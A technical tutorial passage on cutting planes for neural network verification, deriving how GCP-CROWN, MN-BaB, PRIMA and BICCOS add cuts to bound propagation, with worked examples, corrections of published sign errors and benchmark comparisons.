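Since ẑ₃ = x₂ + 1 throughout the box, the inequality ẑ₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ is the same as

ẑ₂ + ẑ₃ ≤ 2.

To check that it holds for every input in the box, consider the two states of neuron 2:

- If z₂ ≤ 0, then ẑ₂ = 0 and the left side is x₂ + 1, which is at most 2.
- If z₂ ≥ 0, then ẑ₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the left side is x₁ + 1, which is also at most 2.

The inequality removes no real behavior of the network, so a lower bound that uses it is still a lower bound on f*. A split constraint, however, excludes real inputs, which the verifier has to examine in another branch.

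Attach a cut multiplier λ ≥ 0 and add λ(ẑ₂ + ẑ₃ − 2) to the output. This sum is never positive for a real input, so by weak duality the result still bounds f from below:

f ≥ 2.9 − 2λ − ẑ₁ − (1 − λ)ẑ₂ − (1 − λ)ẑ₃.

For λ up to 1, the coefficients of ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ remain negative or zero, so the backward pass uses the same upper lines as before. Substituting them and collecting terms gives

f ≥ 0.65 − (0.625 − 0.5λ)(x₁ + x₂).

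The minimum over the box is at (1, 1) and equals

0.65 − 2(0.625 − 0.5λ) = −0.6 + λ.

Every λ with 0.6 < λ ≤ 1 proves the property without branching. At λ = 1 the bound is 0.4, the exact minimum.

Beyond λ = 1, the coefficient of ẑ₂ becomes positive, so its lower line applies. If that line has slope α = 0.5, the bound stays at 0.4 until λ = 1.25 and then falls.

### Why the indicators have to stay

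The cut above involves only post-activations, and a verifier could have found it by examining one neuron. Many classical cuts rely on some variables being integers, so deriving them requires the indicators.

For an illustration, bring back neuron 8 from the section on valid bounds, with z₈ = −x₁ − x₂. It ranges from −2 to 2, and z₁ + z₈ = −1.5 for every input. In the encoding, ẑ ≥ 0 and ẑ ≤ z − l(1 − s) together imply z ≥ l(1 − s), so

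z₁ ≥ −3.5(1 − s₁) and z₈ ≥ −2(1 − s₈).

Adding these and using z₁ + z₈ = −1.5 gives 3.5s₁ + 2s₈ ≤ 4. Multiply this by 0.4 and add 0.2 times s₈ ≤ 1 to get 1.4s₁ + s₈ ≤ 1.8. Because s₁ is not negative, it follows that

s₁ + s₈ ≤ 1.8.

So far every step also holds in the relaxation. But the left side is really a whole number, so it can be at most 1:

s₁ + s₈ ≤ 1.

This cut encodes that the two neurons cannot both be active. The relaxation permits s₁ = 4/7 and s₈ = 1, which violates the cut.

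Rounding down a bound on integer variables gives what *Joint-Range Inequalities for Nonconvex QCQPs* (2026) calls a Chvátal inequality. The paper also describes mixed-integer rounding, which allows a continuous variable. For example, if y is an integer, t ≥ 0 is continuous and y ≤ 1.5 + t, then y ≤ 1 + 2t, because y can reach 2 only if t is at least 0.5.

*Branching via Cutting Plane Selection* (2023) derives another classical family, Gomory mixed-integer cuts, in a similar way. If the right side of an equation isn't a whole number, the continuous terms and the fractional parts of the other terms must add up to the fractional part of the right side plus some whole number k. Either k ≥ 0 or k ≤ −1, and each case implies an inequality. The cut is an inequality that follows from either one.

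None of these arguments can start from z and ẑ, because both are continuous. After projecting s out, the verifier also cannot apply a cut already derived on s, because it no longer has that variable.

We can eliminate the indicators from a single finished cut. The constraint ẑ ≤ us means that s is at least ẑ/u, so s₁ + s₈ ≤ 1 implies 2ẑ₁ + 0.5ẑ₈ ≤ 1. With many cuts, an exact elimination must also combine every pair of cuts in which the same indicator has opposite signs, and the number of resulting inequalities can grow exponentially.

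Zhang and colleagues keep the indicators instead in the GCP-CROWN paper. They examined 65,647 cuts that a commercial MIP solver had generated for image networks, and every one contained at least one indicator.

### The general form of a cut

Zhang and colleagues allow any linear inequality on the pre-activations, post-activations and indicators of any hidden layers. They write a set of N cuts as

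Σ (H⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾ + G⁽ⁱ⁾ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ + Q⁽ⁱ⁾s⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ d,

where the sum runs over the hidden layers i = 1 to L − 1. Each of the matrices H⁽ⁱ⁾, G⁽ⁱ⁾ and Q⁽ⁱ⁾ has one row per cut and one column per neuron in the layer, and d holds the N right-hand sides. For ẑ₂ + ẑ₃ ≤ 2, the row of G is (0, 1, 1), the rows of H and Q are zero, and d is 2.

A single cutting plane can combine neurons from distant layers. For example, it can state that a neuron in layer 2 and a neuron in layer 7 are never active together. A constraint in an ordinary ReLU relaxation cannot express this because it involves only one layer or two adjacent ones.

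### How a cut changes the backward pass

Give the cuts a vector λ of nonnegative multipliers, which Zhang and colleagues print as β. Before the backward pass begins, add to the objective

λᵀ[Σ (H⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾ + G⁽ⁱ⁾ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ + Q⁽ⁱ⁾s⁽ⁱ⁾) − d].

The term −λᵀd goes directly into the constant c. The pass adds each of the other terms when it reaches the layer whose variables that term contains, so one multiplier can act in several layers.

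At layer i, the expression has a row A of coefficients on the post-activations, and adding the cuts changes this row to A + λᵀG. For one neuron in the layer, let a be its entry in A + λᵀG and q its entry in λᵀQ. The cuts' pre-activation terms are the simplest to handle. After the pass replaces ẑ with a line in z, it adds the neuron's entry in λᵀH to the coefficient of z, just as β-CROWN does with the split term.

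Handling the indicator takes more care because the pass must remove both ẑ and s. Zhang and colleagues derive the rule from the dual of the whole LP, but working through one unstable neuron gives the same rule.

If a ≥ 0, the pass uses the lower line αz as before. The term qs contributes its minimum over the range of s, which is 0 if q is positive and q if q is negative.

If a < 0, write C = −a. The neuron contributes −Cẑ + qs, and a lower bound on this requires an upper limit on ẑ. The encoding supplies two, us and z − l(1 − s). Multiply the first by γ and the second by π, where both weights are nonnegative and γ + π = C. Then

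−Cẑ + qs ≥ −πz + πl + (q − γu − πl)s.

Since s lies between 0 and 1, the last term is at least min(0, q − γu − πl). The pass can therefore drop s and keep the constant

πl + min(0, q − γu − πl).

It remains to choose π. With γ = C − π, the expression q − γu − πl equals q − uC + (u − l)π. While it is negative, increasing π raises the constant at rate u. After it reaches zero, increasing π further lowers the constant at rate |l|. The best choice is the turning point,

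π* = (uC − q)/(u − l),

or the nearer end of the range from 0 to C if this value falls outside it. The neuron then contributes −π*z + h, where

- h = lπ* if lC ≤ q ≤ uC;
- h = 0 if q ≥ uC, which makes π* = 0;
- h = q if q ≤ lC, which makes π* = C.

When q = 0, π* is C times the slope of the triangle's top edge, and the rule reduces to CROWN's. In the first case the contribution is −π*(z − l), so changing q rotates the upper line about its left endpoint (l, 0).

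We can think of q as a penalty for treating the neuron as active. A positive q flattens the line. Once q reaches uC, it is at least as large as anything the neuron could subtract from the output, so the contribution is zero, as if the neuron were inactive. A negative q makes the line steeper, and once q is as low as lC, the contribution is −Cz + q, as if the neuron were active with s = 1.

For the whole network, the pass becomes:

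```
A = W[L];  c = b[L] − λ·d
for i = L−1, ..., 1:
    a = A + λᵀG[i]
    q = λᵀQ[i]
    for each neuron, set its coefficient e on z:
        a      if always active
        0      if always inactive
        αa     if unstable and a ≥ 0
        −π*    if unstable and a < 0
    c = c + the sum of h over the unstable neurons
    e = e + λᵀH[i]
    c = c + e·b[i]
    A = e·W[i]
return A·x0 + c − ε‖A‖₁
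```

The formula for h also covers a ≥ 0 if C is set to zero there. The final norm assumes a box-shaped input region. A cut that includes network inputs also requires adding its input coefficients to A just before the last line. Such cuts are common. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, 65,197 cuts contained at least one input.

The new operations are matrix products and elementwise comparisons, which a GPU performs well. All subproblems can share the same cuts while each keeps its own λ. (A split fixes an indicator at 0 or 1, which requires a further adjustment to the rule.)

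The verifier optimizes λ and the slopes together by gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues take 20 Adam steps. On most benchmarks, their learning rate for the multipliers starts at 0.02 and shrinks by 10% after each step. At these settings, a multiplier that starts at zero moves by at most about 0.18 in one run, which would raise the bound on the example only to about −0.42. A verifier with a single useful cut would therefore do better with larger steps, but a real problem may have hundreds of cuts or more, and their small contributions add up.

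### β-CROWN and multi-neuron constraints as special cases

A split is the simplest constraint the general form can express. The neuron's column of H contains 1 for the split z ≤ 0 and −1 for z ≥ 0. All other entries of H, G and Q are zero, as is d. The split neuron also moves to the inactive or active class, so it has no relaxation. The term λᵀH then equals the βᵀS of β-CROWN. Without cuts, GCP-CROWN performs the same calculation as β-CROWN on a split subproblem and as CROWN on an unsplit one.

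Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, had already gone part of the way. Their verifier, MN-BaB, adds constraints on the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs in the same layer, each with its own multiplier. In the letters used here, the coefficients on the pre-activations become

(A + λᵀG)D + λᵀH + βᵀS,

where D again holds the slopes of the lines. This is GCP-CROWN's rule without the indicators. It needs no π*, because nothing in it changes the triangle's top edge.

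Ferrari and colleagues derive their rule directly, without the dual of an LP, by adding each layer's constraints when the pass reaches that layer. They also say that constraints across arbitrary layers would work if the verifier added them at the start of the pass. The essential addition in GCP-CROWN is therefore the indicators. Zhang and colleagues explain that they started from the LP because the indicators do not appear in a direct derivation.

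In MN-BaB, Ferrari and colleagues also use the multipliers to choose which neurons to split. They score each neuron by summing the absolute values of its entries in λᵀG and λᵀH, since a large entry means that the bound is sensitive to that neuron through the added constraints. They use this score because earlier ones, such as BaBSR's, ignore those constraints.

### The remaining gap to the linear program

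With fixed intermediate bounds, β-CROWN's best bound equals the optimum of the corresponding LP. Zhang and colleagues warn that GCP-CROWN doesn't have this guarantee. Even the best α and λ may give a looser bound than an LP solver with the same cuts, because the closed form sets π and γ separately for each neuron, without regard to the rest of the dual problem. They point out that a verifier could recover the LP's optimum by optimizing π and γ as well.

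A cut on an indicator in the example network shows the effect. If neuron 1 is active, ẑ₂ is at most 0.5, as the branch z₁ ≥ 0 showed earlier. If neuron 1 is inactive, ẑ₂ can be as high as 2. One inequality covers both cases:

ẑ₂ + 1.5s₁ ≤ 2.

With multiplier λ, neuron 1 has C = 1 and q = 1.5λ, so π* = (0.5 − 1.5λ)/4 until this reaches zero at λ = 1/3. The backward pass gives

f ≥ 2.9 − 2λ − π*(z₁ + 3.5) − (1 − λ)(0.5z₂ + 1) − z₃,

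and its minimum, at (1, 1), is −0.6 + 0.5λ. The best value is about −0.433, at λ = 1/3. For a larger λ, q exceeds uC, the contribution of neuron 1 stays at zero, and the bound falls.

An LP solver with the same cut would return about −0.386. At its solution, x₁ = 6/7, x₂ = 1 and s₁ = 5/7, and both the lower limit ẑ₁ ≥ z₁ and the upper limit ẑ₁ ≤ 0.5s₁ hold with equality. Both limits have positive multipliers in the LP's dual.

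GCP-CROWN's closed form uses only one side. Zhang and colleagues justify this by observing that a neuron's upper and lower limits are normally both tight only where the edges of its triangle meet. But the cut lowers s₁, and with it the upper limit, until the two limits meet elsewhere.

Rewriting the cut closes the gap in this example. Since s₁ ≥ 2ẑ₁, the cut implies

3ẑ₁ + ẑ₂ ≤ 2,

which contains no indicator. With λ = 3/7, the coefficient of ẑ₁ is positive, so the lower line applies. Setting its slope to 1 gives the bound −0.386, the same as the LP. The same substitution would improve the general rule. When q exceeds uC, the neuron's contribution is at least (q/u − C)ẑ, which the pass could bound with an adjustable slope instead of setting it to zero.

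These differences affect only how tight the bound is. It remains valid as long as the cuts themselves are valid.

### Sign errors in the published theorem

The formulas above differ in three places from Zhang and colleagues' printed theorem. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) restates the theorem for a later method, BICCOS, and corrects two of the three places.

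Both papers use a vector ν for the negatives of the coefficients on z, and ν̂ for the negative of a, so C is the positive part of ν̂:

| Part of the theorem | Printed for GCP-CROWN | Consistent form |
|---|---|---|
| Input term | −ε‖ν⁽¹⁾ᵀW⁽¹⁾x₀‖₁ | −ν⁽¹⁾ᵀW⁽¹⁾x₀ − ε‖ν⁽¹⁾ᵀW⁽¹⁾‖₁ |
| Numerator of π* | uC + λᵀQ | uC − λᵀQ |
| Lower-line term | −α·min(ν̂, 0) | +α·min(ν̂, 0) |

The input term should have the same form as in β-CROWN's closed form, but the printed version puts x₀ inside the norm. In the example network x₀ is the origin, so the printed term would be zero and the unsplit bound would be 0.65, which exceeds the true minimum of 0.4.

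The sign in π* follows from a lemma in Zhang and colleagues' appendix. The lemma has a plus sign before a number that the proof sets to −λᵀQ, so the plus should become a minus.

An example shows why the sign matters. Let the output be −ẑ₂, whose minimum over the box is −2, and let the cut be ẑ₂ − 2s₂ ≤ 0. This cut is already one of the encoding's constraints, so it cannot tighten anything. With λ = 0.25, C is 0.75 and λᵀQ is −0.5. The minus sign gives π* = 0.5 and the correct bound of −2, whereas the plus sign gives π* = 0.25 and a false bound of −1.

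The third difference is in the term for the lower line. Zhang and colleagues define the negative part of ν̂ as min(ν̂, 0) and put a minus sign before α. Together, these would replace the lower line αz with −αz, which lies above the ReLU when z is negative and α is positive. Zhou and colleagues define the negative part as a nonnegative number, −min(ν̂, 0), but use a plus sign, which causes the same error. Each paper's sign would be right with the other's definition. The dual equations in Zhou and colleagues' appendix give the consistent form, which the procedure above uses.

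## Cuts generated by an integer programming solver

GCP-CROWN can use any valid cuts, but it needs another program to find them. In the GCP-CROWN paper, Zhang and colleagues get the cuts from a commercial mixed integer programming (MIP) solver. They had noticed that such solvers quickly settled some properties on which specialized verifiers ran out of time, occasionally without any branching. A MIP solver computes bounds slowly, but the cuts it adds before branching can leave few branches to explore.

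### Running the solver beside the search

The GPU runs branch and bound, with GCP-CROWN as the bounding step. At the same time, separate processes on the CPU run cplex, IBM's MIP solver, on the zero-or-one encoding from the previous section. An image classifier needs one cplex process for each rival class, because each rival defines a different output f. Zhang and colleagues turn off all branching in cplex so that it works only on cuts.

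The GPU search never waits for CPLEX. At each iteration it checks for new cuts, adds any it finds to the matrices H, G and Q, and uses them in all later bounds. Until the first cuts arrive, the verifier computes the same bounds as β-CROWN.

Zhang and colleagues generate the cuts with CPLEX because Gurobi doesn't let users export its cuts. Gurobi is usually faster on verification problems, and they use it for a baseline that gives the whole problem to a MIP solver.

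GCP-CROWN also changes the order of the search. Most verifiers work on the subproblems with the lowest bounds first. When more subproblems are open than fit in a batch, GCP-CROWN instead takes those with the highest bounds, which need few cuts or none. Splitting the harder subproblems early would produce many descendants before the strong cuts were available. Search order normally makes little difference when the property is true, but it matters here because the bounds get tighter as the solver generates cuts.

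For the same reason, the verifier starts with the rival class whose initial bound is closest to zero, which gives CPLEX more time to find cuts for the harder classes.

### One list of cuts for every subproblem

cplex derives its cuts for the whole input region C, before any split. Every input in a subproblem also belongs to C, so it satisfies all of these cuts. If cplex were allowed to branch, it could use a branching decision to derive a cut, and that cut might be false in other parts of the tree.

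A cut can become more useful after a split. The previous section used the cut ẑ₂ + 1.5s₁ ≤ 2 on the example network. In the branch z₁ ≥ 0, the indicator s₁ is 1, so the cut becomes ẑ₂ ≤ 0.5 and raises the branch's bound from −0.6 to −0.1, even with the old intermediate bounds. In the branch z₁ ≤ 0, the indicator is 0, so the cut becomes ẑ₂ ≤ 2, which adds nothing.

The verifier has to account for these fixed indicators. In their BICCOS paper, Zhou and colleagues point out that the original GCP-CROWN theorem covers only indicators that are still free, so applying it after a split could give incorrect results. Rewriting the cuts for each subproblem would be slow because every subproblem has different splits. Zhou and colleagues instead extend the theorem so that all subproblems can keep sharing one unmodified list of cuts.

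A badly chosen multiplier only loosens a bound, but an invalid cut could exclude a real counterexample from every subproblem at once. A certificate for the finished proof would therefore have to include a justification for each cut used in the proof.

### Deriving a cut from a fractional indicator

A MIP solver can use standard rules to derive the cut ẑ₂ + ẑ₃ ≤ 2, which the previous section derived by examining neuron 2. The LP relaxation of the example has its minimum at the corner (1, 1), with s₂ = 0.5. A ReLU is either active or inactive, so s₂ must be 0 or 1, and the solver searches for an inequality that excludes this point.

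Let w = ẑ₂ + ẑ₃ − 2, which is the same as ẑ₂ + x₂ − 1. The encoding and the limits on the inputs imply

w ≤ 2s₂ and w ≤ 2 − 2s₂.

At s₂ = 0.5, both inequalities allow w to be as large as 1.

We can derive a Gomory mixed-integer cut from two cases for s₂. If s₂ ≤ 0, then w ≤ 2s₂ ≤ 0. If s₂ ≥ 1, then w ≤ 2 − 2s₂ ≤ 0. Both cases give the cut w ≤ 0.

Mixed-integer rounding turns s₂ ≤ 0.5 + t, with t ≥ 0, into s₂ ≤ 2t. Adding 2s₂ to both sides of 2s₂ ≤ 2 − w and dividing by 4 gives

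s₂ ≤ 0.5 + (2s₂ − w)/4.

The last term is nonnegative, so it can serve as t. Rounding then gives s₂ ≤ (2s₂ − w)/2, which simplifies to w ≤ 0 again.

### The cuts for 39 hard properties

Zhang and colleagues examined the cuts that CPLEX produced for oval21, a competition benchmark of small networks that classify color images. It has 30 images with nine rival classes each, which gives 270 properties. Bound propagation with tuned slopes proved most of them immediately, leaving 39 that needed branching, cuts or both.

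The verifier used between 318 and 4,162 cuts for each of these 39 properties, with an average of 1,683. Before branching, the mean lower bound was −2.54. The cuts raised it by 0.51 on average (range 0.04 to 1.54), which was enough to prove four properties without any splits.

Cuts alone closed only about a fifth of the average distance to zero. Most of their value must therefore come from the search, where the same cuts help every subproblem and a slightly better bound can eliminate a whole subtree.

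All 65,647 cuts contain an indicator variable, about 79% contain a post-activation variable, and about 36% contain a pre-activation variable. Of all the cuts, 65,301 involve variables from more than one layer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that single-layer cuts, which earlier verifiers used, are not the best choice in general.

The counts are weaker evidence for this than they look. As noted in the previous section, 65,197 of the cuts contain a network input. Each of these also contains an indicator from a hidden layer, so it automatically spans two layers if the input counts as a layer. Whether a cut spans layers can also depend on how the solver writes it. In the example network, ẑ₂ + x₂ ≤ 1 combines an input with a hidden neuron, while the equivalent ẑ₂ + ẑ₃ ≤ 2 uses only hidden neurons from the same layer. The counts also don't measure how much each cut improved the bound.

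### Why one layer at a time is not enough

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) gives a firmer argument by proving that, for some networks, no convex relaxation that treats one layer at a time gives the exact bound, even if it considers all the neurons in that layer together. The proof uses a network whose first part can produce only certain combinations of values. The convex hull of those combinations also contains combinations that the first part can't produce, and the later layers reach their extreme values there.

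A small network shows the effect. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and its neurons are numbered from 9 to avoid a clash with earlier examples:

z₉ = x and z₁₀ = −x in the first hidden layer,

z₁₁ = ẑ₉ − ẑ₁₀ and z₁₂ = ẑ₉ in the second,

y = ẑ₁₁ − ẑ₁₂ at the output.

The output is always 0, because ẑ₉ and ẑ₁₀ are never both positive. The possible pairs (ẑ₉, ẑ₁₀) form two line segments, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Their convex hull is a triangle that also contains (0.5, 0.5). At that point ẑ₁₁ = 0 and ẑ₁₂ = 0.5, so the output would be −0.5. Treating the second layer exactly doesn't rule out this output, because the impossible pair (0.5, 0.5) comes from the first layer.

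The cut ẑ₁₂ ≤ ẑ₁₁ restores the exact answer. It involves only second-layer neurons, but proving it requires reasoning about both layers together.

Considering several layers at once doesn't fully remove the limit. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* also proves that, for any fixed fraction below 100%, a relaxation covering that fraction of the layers is inexact for some networks. The proof inserts layers that only separate the layers whose interaction matters. A MIP encoding contains the whole network, so it doesn't restrict the solver to cuts from nearby layers.

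### Constraints over groups of neurons

Constraints from a single layer are still useful in practice, and they don't require a MIP encoding of the whole network. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk et al., 2021) derives them for small overlapping groups of neurons. It divides a layer into sets, usually of 50 or 100 neurons, and selects many groups of three within each set. The overlap links neurons that don't share a group.

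For each group of neurons, PRIMA first computes limits on the pre-activations and on their sums and differences. It then splits the region within these limits into one piece for each combination of active and inactive neurons, which gives eight pieces for a group of three. The ReLUs are linear within each piece, so PRIMA can describe their outputs exactly there. Finally, it computes a convex region that contains all the pieces, and the sides of this region are the new constraints.

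Neurons 1 and 2 of the main example form such a group. The input box implies z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0.5 and z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0.5. From these it follows that

2ẑ₂ + z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0.5.

The left side is z₁ − z₂ if neuron 2 is inactive and z₁ + z₂ if it is active. In terms of the inputs, the constraint is ẑ₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, which is the earlier cut in another form, so it gives the same bound of 0.4.

The hardest step is computing the convex region. Computing it exactly takes several minutes for each group of four ReLUs. Müller and colleagues use an approximation that takes less than 50 milliseconds and always contains the exact region, so the constraints stay valid. They found it best to use the time saved to process more groups of three ReLUs rather than larger groups.

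PRIMA adds all the constraints to an LP and solves it on a CPU. On a digit-recognition network with five layers of 100 neurons, it proved robustness for 510 of 960 images, averaging 159 seconds per image. An earlier method that computed exact regions for fewer groups proved robustness for 441 images, averaging 307 seconds. In these tests PRIMA also used MIP encodings to tighten the bounds on some neurons, so the group constraints may not explain the whole difference.

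Of 100 images, PRIMA verified 57 on one network, compared with β-CROWN's 43, but on another it verified 43 to β-CROWN's 46. In later results collected by Zhang and colleagues, β-CROWN did better than PRIMA on all seven networks compared, including these two. β-CROWN may have improved in the meantime. Müller and colleagues identified PRIMA's CPU solver as its main bottleneck and suggested combining the group constraints with β-CROWN's GPU solver.

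Ferrari and colleagues built such a combination in MN-BaB, which takes its constraints from PRIMA and optimizes their multipliers on a GPU during branch and bound. To measure the effect of the constraints, they ran MN-BaB with and without them on 100 images for each of two networks. The networks have the same architecture, but the training of ResNet6-B made it more robust and easier to verify:

| Network | Search | Images proved and average time, no group constraints | With group constraints |
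|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet6-A | no branching | 30, 0.4 s | 39, 13.2 s |
| ResNet6-A | BaBSR | 42, 247.1 s | 47, 212.8 s |
| ResNet6-B | no branching | 58, 0.7 s | 61, 4.1 s |
| ResNet6-B | BaBSR | 61, 78.3 s | 63, 65.5 s |

The constraints make each bound much slower to compute without branching, but with branching they reduce the number of subproblems needed to reach a given bound by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which more than makes up for the slowdown. Average times fall by a much smaller factor, partly because each subproblem takes longer and partly because properties that time out dominate the average.

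On ResNet6-A, choosing splits by the constraints' multipliers raised the number of proved images from 47 to 51. Ferrari and colleagues then divided each neuron's score by the estimated computation its split would require, which raised the number to 55. A split in an early layer requires more computation because the verifier recomputes the intermediate bounds of all later layers.

### Constraints for only a few neurons

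Building constraints for every layer can take more time than it saves. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) build them for only two or three neurons at a time. They score the unstable neurons with a formula adapted from a branching rule, since a neuron worth splitting probably has a relaxation that is too loose. They then choose the layer with the highest total score and the few highest-scoring neurons in it.

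Their method fixes the coefficients of each constraint in advance and tunes only the constant. Each neuron contributes a term ẑ − mz, where m is the slope of its upper or lower line, and the constraint adds or subtracts these terms. For neurons 1 and 2 of the main example, adding the terms with the upper slopes gives

(ẑ₁ − 0.125z₁) + (ẑ₂ − 0.5z₂) ≤ t.

The two upper lines alone give t = 0.4375 + 1 = 1.4375. The method tightens this by bounding the left side separately for each combination of active and inactive neurons, using a dual method related to β-CROWN's, and keeping the largest bound. The bound is 0.4375 whenever neuron 1 is active and 1.1875 whenever it is inactive, so t = 1.1875. This raises the output bound from −0.6 to −0.35. PRIMA's constraint reached 0.4 because PRIMA also chooses the coefficients.

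Two neurons give 4 ways to combine the signs, three give 20, and four give 72, so Shmuel and Katz stop at three. The LP solver Gurobi then uses the new constraints to tighten the bounds on individual neurons, and the procedure repeats up to ten times. It runs only before the first split, because repeating it in every subproblem would take too long.

Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness queries for digit-recognition networks with 280 to 800 hidden neurons. Marabou solved 301 queries with constraints for only some of the neurons, compared with 202 using its usual bounds. With constraints for nearly all neurons, it solved only 94 within the time limit of almost four hours. But on one network, the full set of constraints solved all 36 queries, while the partial set solved 29. The partial set also slowed down many queries that Marabou could already solve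 quickly.

Most of these networks use leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. Shmuel and Katz leave a comparison with PRIMA and β-CROWN to future work. Their results are good evidence for choosing neurons selectively within Marabou, but it is unclear how much the method would improve a verifier that runs on a GPU.

### When the solver returns no cuts

Network size is the main limit on the CPLEX approach, because CPLEX has to solve LP relaxations of the whole network before it can derive cuts from their solutions. Zhou and colleagues report that on larger networks the solver may return no cuts before the verifier's time limit. The method did not scale to the networks in the CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks.

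On a color-image network with about 16,600 neurons, Zhang and colleagues found that the Gurobi baseline verified 27% of the test images, while β-CROWN verified 46.5% in less than a tenth of the average time. PRIMA's constraints scale to larger networks because each involves only a small group of neurons. Müller and colleagues applied them to a steering network with more than 100,000 neurons in about 130 seconds per image, although they still had to solve a large LP at the end.

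If CPLEX returns no cuts, the proof is still valid, but the extra CPU work does not help the search. BICCOS avoids depending on CPLEX by deriving cuts from subproblems that the search has already closed.

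## Cuts inferred from subproblems already verified

Ordinary branch and bound discards a subproblem after proving the property on it, and keeps nothing from the proof. But the proof shows that no counterexample has that combination of ReLU states, and this may help elsewhere in the search. BICCOS ("branch-and-bound inferred cuts with constraint strengthening"), the method of Zhou and colleagues, turns this information into a cut and shares it with every other subproblem.

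These cuts are available even for the CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet networks, where CPLEX could not solve the first LP relaxation within 200 seconds.

### From a closed subproblem to a cut

In the example network, the subproblem with z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 has a lower bound of 0.4, so no counterexample has both neurons active. An active neuron has indicator 1, so this combination has s₁ + s₂ = 2. For the other three combinations, the sum is 0 or 1. The cut

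s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1

therefore excludes this combination and no other.

The subproblem with z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 also closes at 0.4. The sum s₁ + (1 − s₂) is 2 for this combination and at most 1 for the others. Requiring it to be at most 1 gives the cut s₁ − s₂ ≤ 0.

The same counting works for any number of splits. Each active split contributes s, each inactive split contributes 1 − s, and the total must be at least 1 below the number of splits. Moving the constants to the right gives the general inferred cut:

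(sum of s over active splits) − (sum of s over inactive splits) ≤ (number of active splits) − 1.

BICCOS also merges pairs of cuts where it can. Adding the two cuts above gives 2s₁ ≤ 1. Since s₁ is a whole number in the real network, this means s₁ ≤ 0, so no counterexample has neuron 1 active.

### The verdict and the minimum

Unlike the cuts from CPLEX, which hold for every real input, an inferred cut may exclude some real inputs. In the example, the branch z₁ ≤ 0 covers 31/32 of the input box. Once the verifier has closed this branch, it infers the cut s₁ ≥ 1, which excludes nearly all of the real inputs. The cut is safe because the verifier has already proved the property for the inputs it excludes.

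Later cuts may depend on earlier ones, so the argument considers them in order. Suppose some input x is a counterexample. Before there are any cuts, every bound is valid at x, so the first subproblem to close cannot contain x. This means x violates at least one of that subproblem's splits and therefore satisfies the first cut. Bounds computed with this cut are still valid at x, so the next subproblem to close cannot contain x either, and x satisfies the second cut. By induction, no cut excludes x, and the search never closes the subproblem that contains it.

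A certificate for the finished proof would have to preserve this order, because the justification for one cut may use the cuts before it.

The minimum of f, however, may change. In the example, f reaches its minimum of 0.4 at (1, 1), where neuron 1 is active. The cut s₁ ≤ 0 removes this input, and the minimum over the remaining inputs is 0.9. A lower bound of 0.8 computed with this cut would be correct for those inputs but not for f*. To recover a lower bound on f*, the verifier would have to include the bounds of the subproblems that produced the cuts.

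### Why a full-length cut does nothing

An inferred cut that includes every split on its path has no effect in the tree that produced it. Every other open subproblem fixes at least one neuron on that path the opposite way. That neuron contributes 0 to the count of matching states and the others contribute at most 1 each, so the cut already holds, even when their indicators are fractional. In the example, the cut s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1 adds nothing on the branch z₁ ≤ 0, where s₁ = 0 and the cut becomes s₂ ≤ 1.

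The cut becomes useful when it involves fewer neurons. Zhou and colleagues prove that a cut built from a subset of the splits is strictly stronger, since every combination that satisfies the shorter cut also satisfies the longer one. Removing a split doubles the number of combinations the cut excludes.

Short cuts also have more effect on the relaxation, where indicators can be fractions. A cut on two active neurons allows both indicators to be 0.5, but a cut on ten allows all ten to be 0.9, which barely restricts the LP.

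### Constraint strengthening

To shorten a cut, BICCOS looks for splits that the proof did not need. For each subproblem that closes, it takes these steps:

1. Score each split by how much the lower bound rose when the search added it.
2. Keep every split with a positive multiplier, because that constraint is contributing to the bound.
3. Among the splits with zero multipliers, drop those whose scores are in the lowest part of the ranking, usually the lower half.
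4. Compute the bound again with only the remaining splits and the cuts found so far.
5. If the bound still proves the property, add the shorter cut.

In the subproblem with z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, both multipliers are zero. Splitting neuron 1 left the bound at −0.6, so its score is 0. Splitting neuron 2 raised the bound to 0.4, so its score is 1.0. BICCOS drops the split on neuron 1 and recomputes the bound with z₂ ≥ 0 alone. The bound is still 0.4, which gives the cut s₂ ≤ 0.

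This cut can tighten the bound on the branch z₁ ≤ 0, where neuron 2 has not been split. Without any multipliers, the bound is −0.1. With a cut multiplier λ between 0 and 2, it becomes −0.1 + 0.5λ, so any λ in that range above 0.2 makes the bound positive and verifies the branch. At λ = 2, the bound is 0.9, which is the exact minimum on this branch.

The example also shows why a zero multiplier is not enough reason to drop a split. Neuron 2 has a zero multiplier, but removing its split restores the triangle relaxation and lowers the bound to −0.6. A split both adds a constraint and replaces the triangle with an exact line, and the multiplier measures only the effect of the constraint. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the scores as well, and the final check ensures that a poor guess cannot produce an invalid cut.

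The check requires another bound computation for each closed subproblem, although a GPU can process many in a batch. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues try to shorten each cut only once, and only in the first 40 rounds of branching. Repeated attempts could produce shorter cuts but would take more time.

BICCOS also searches the tree breadth first. Subproblems near the root have few splits, so their cuts are short even before strengthening, and finding these cuts early can close many later subproblems. Search order therefore matters more than in β-CROWN, where it made little difference to the total work for a true property.

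### Multi-tree search

Full-length cuts can still be useful in a different tree. If one tree starts by splitting neuron 1 and another by splitting neuron 2, a subproblem in the second tree need not contradict the first tree's cuts. BICCOS therefore grows several trees before the main search begins.

At each branching point, BICCOS tries several neurons instead of choosing one. Every cut applies to all the trees because it holds for the whole verification problem. A cut from one tree may verify a subproblem in another, and that subproblem then produces a new cut. BICCOS prioritizes the subproblems with the highest lower bounds because they are closest to being proved.

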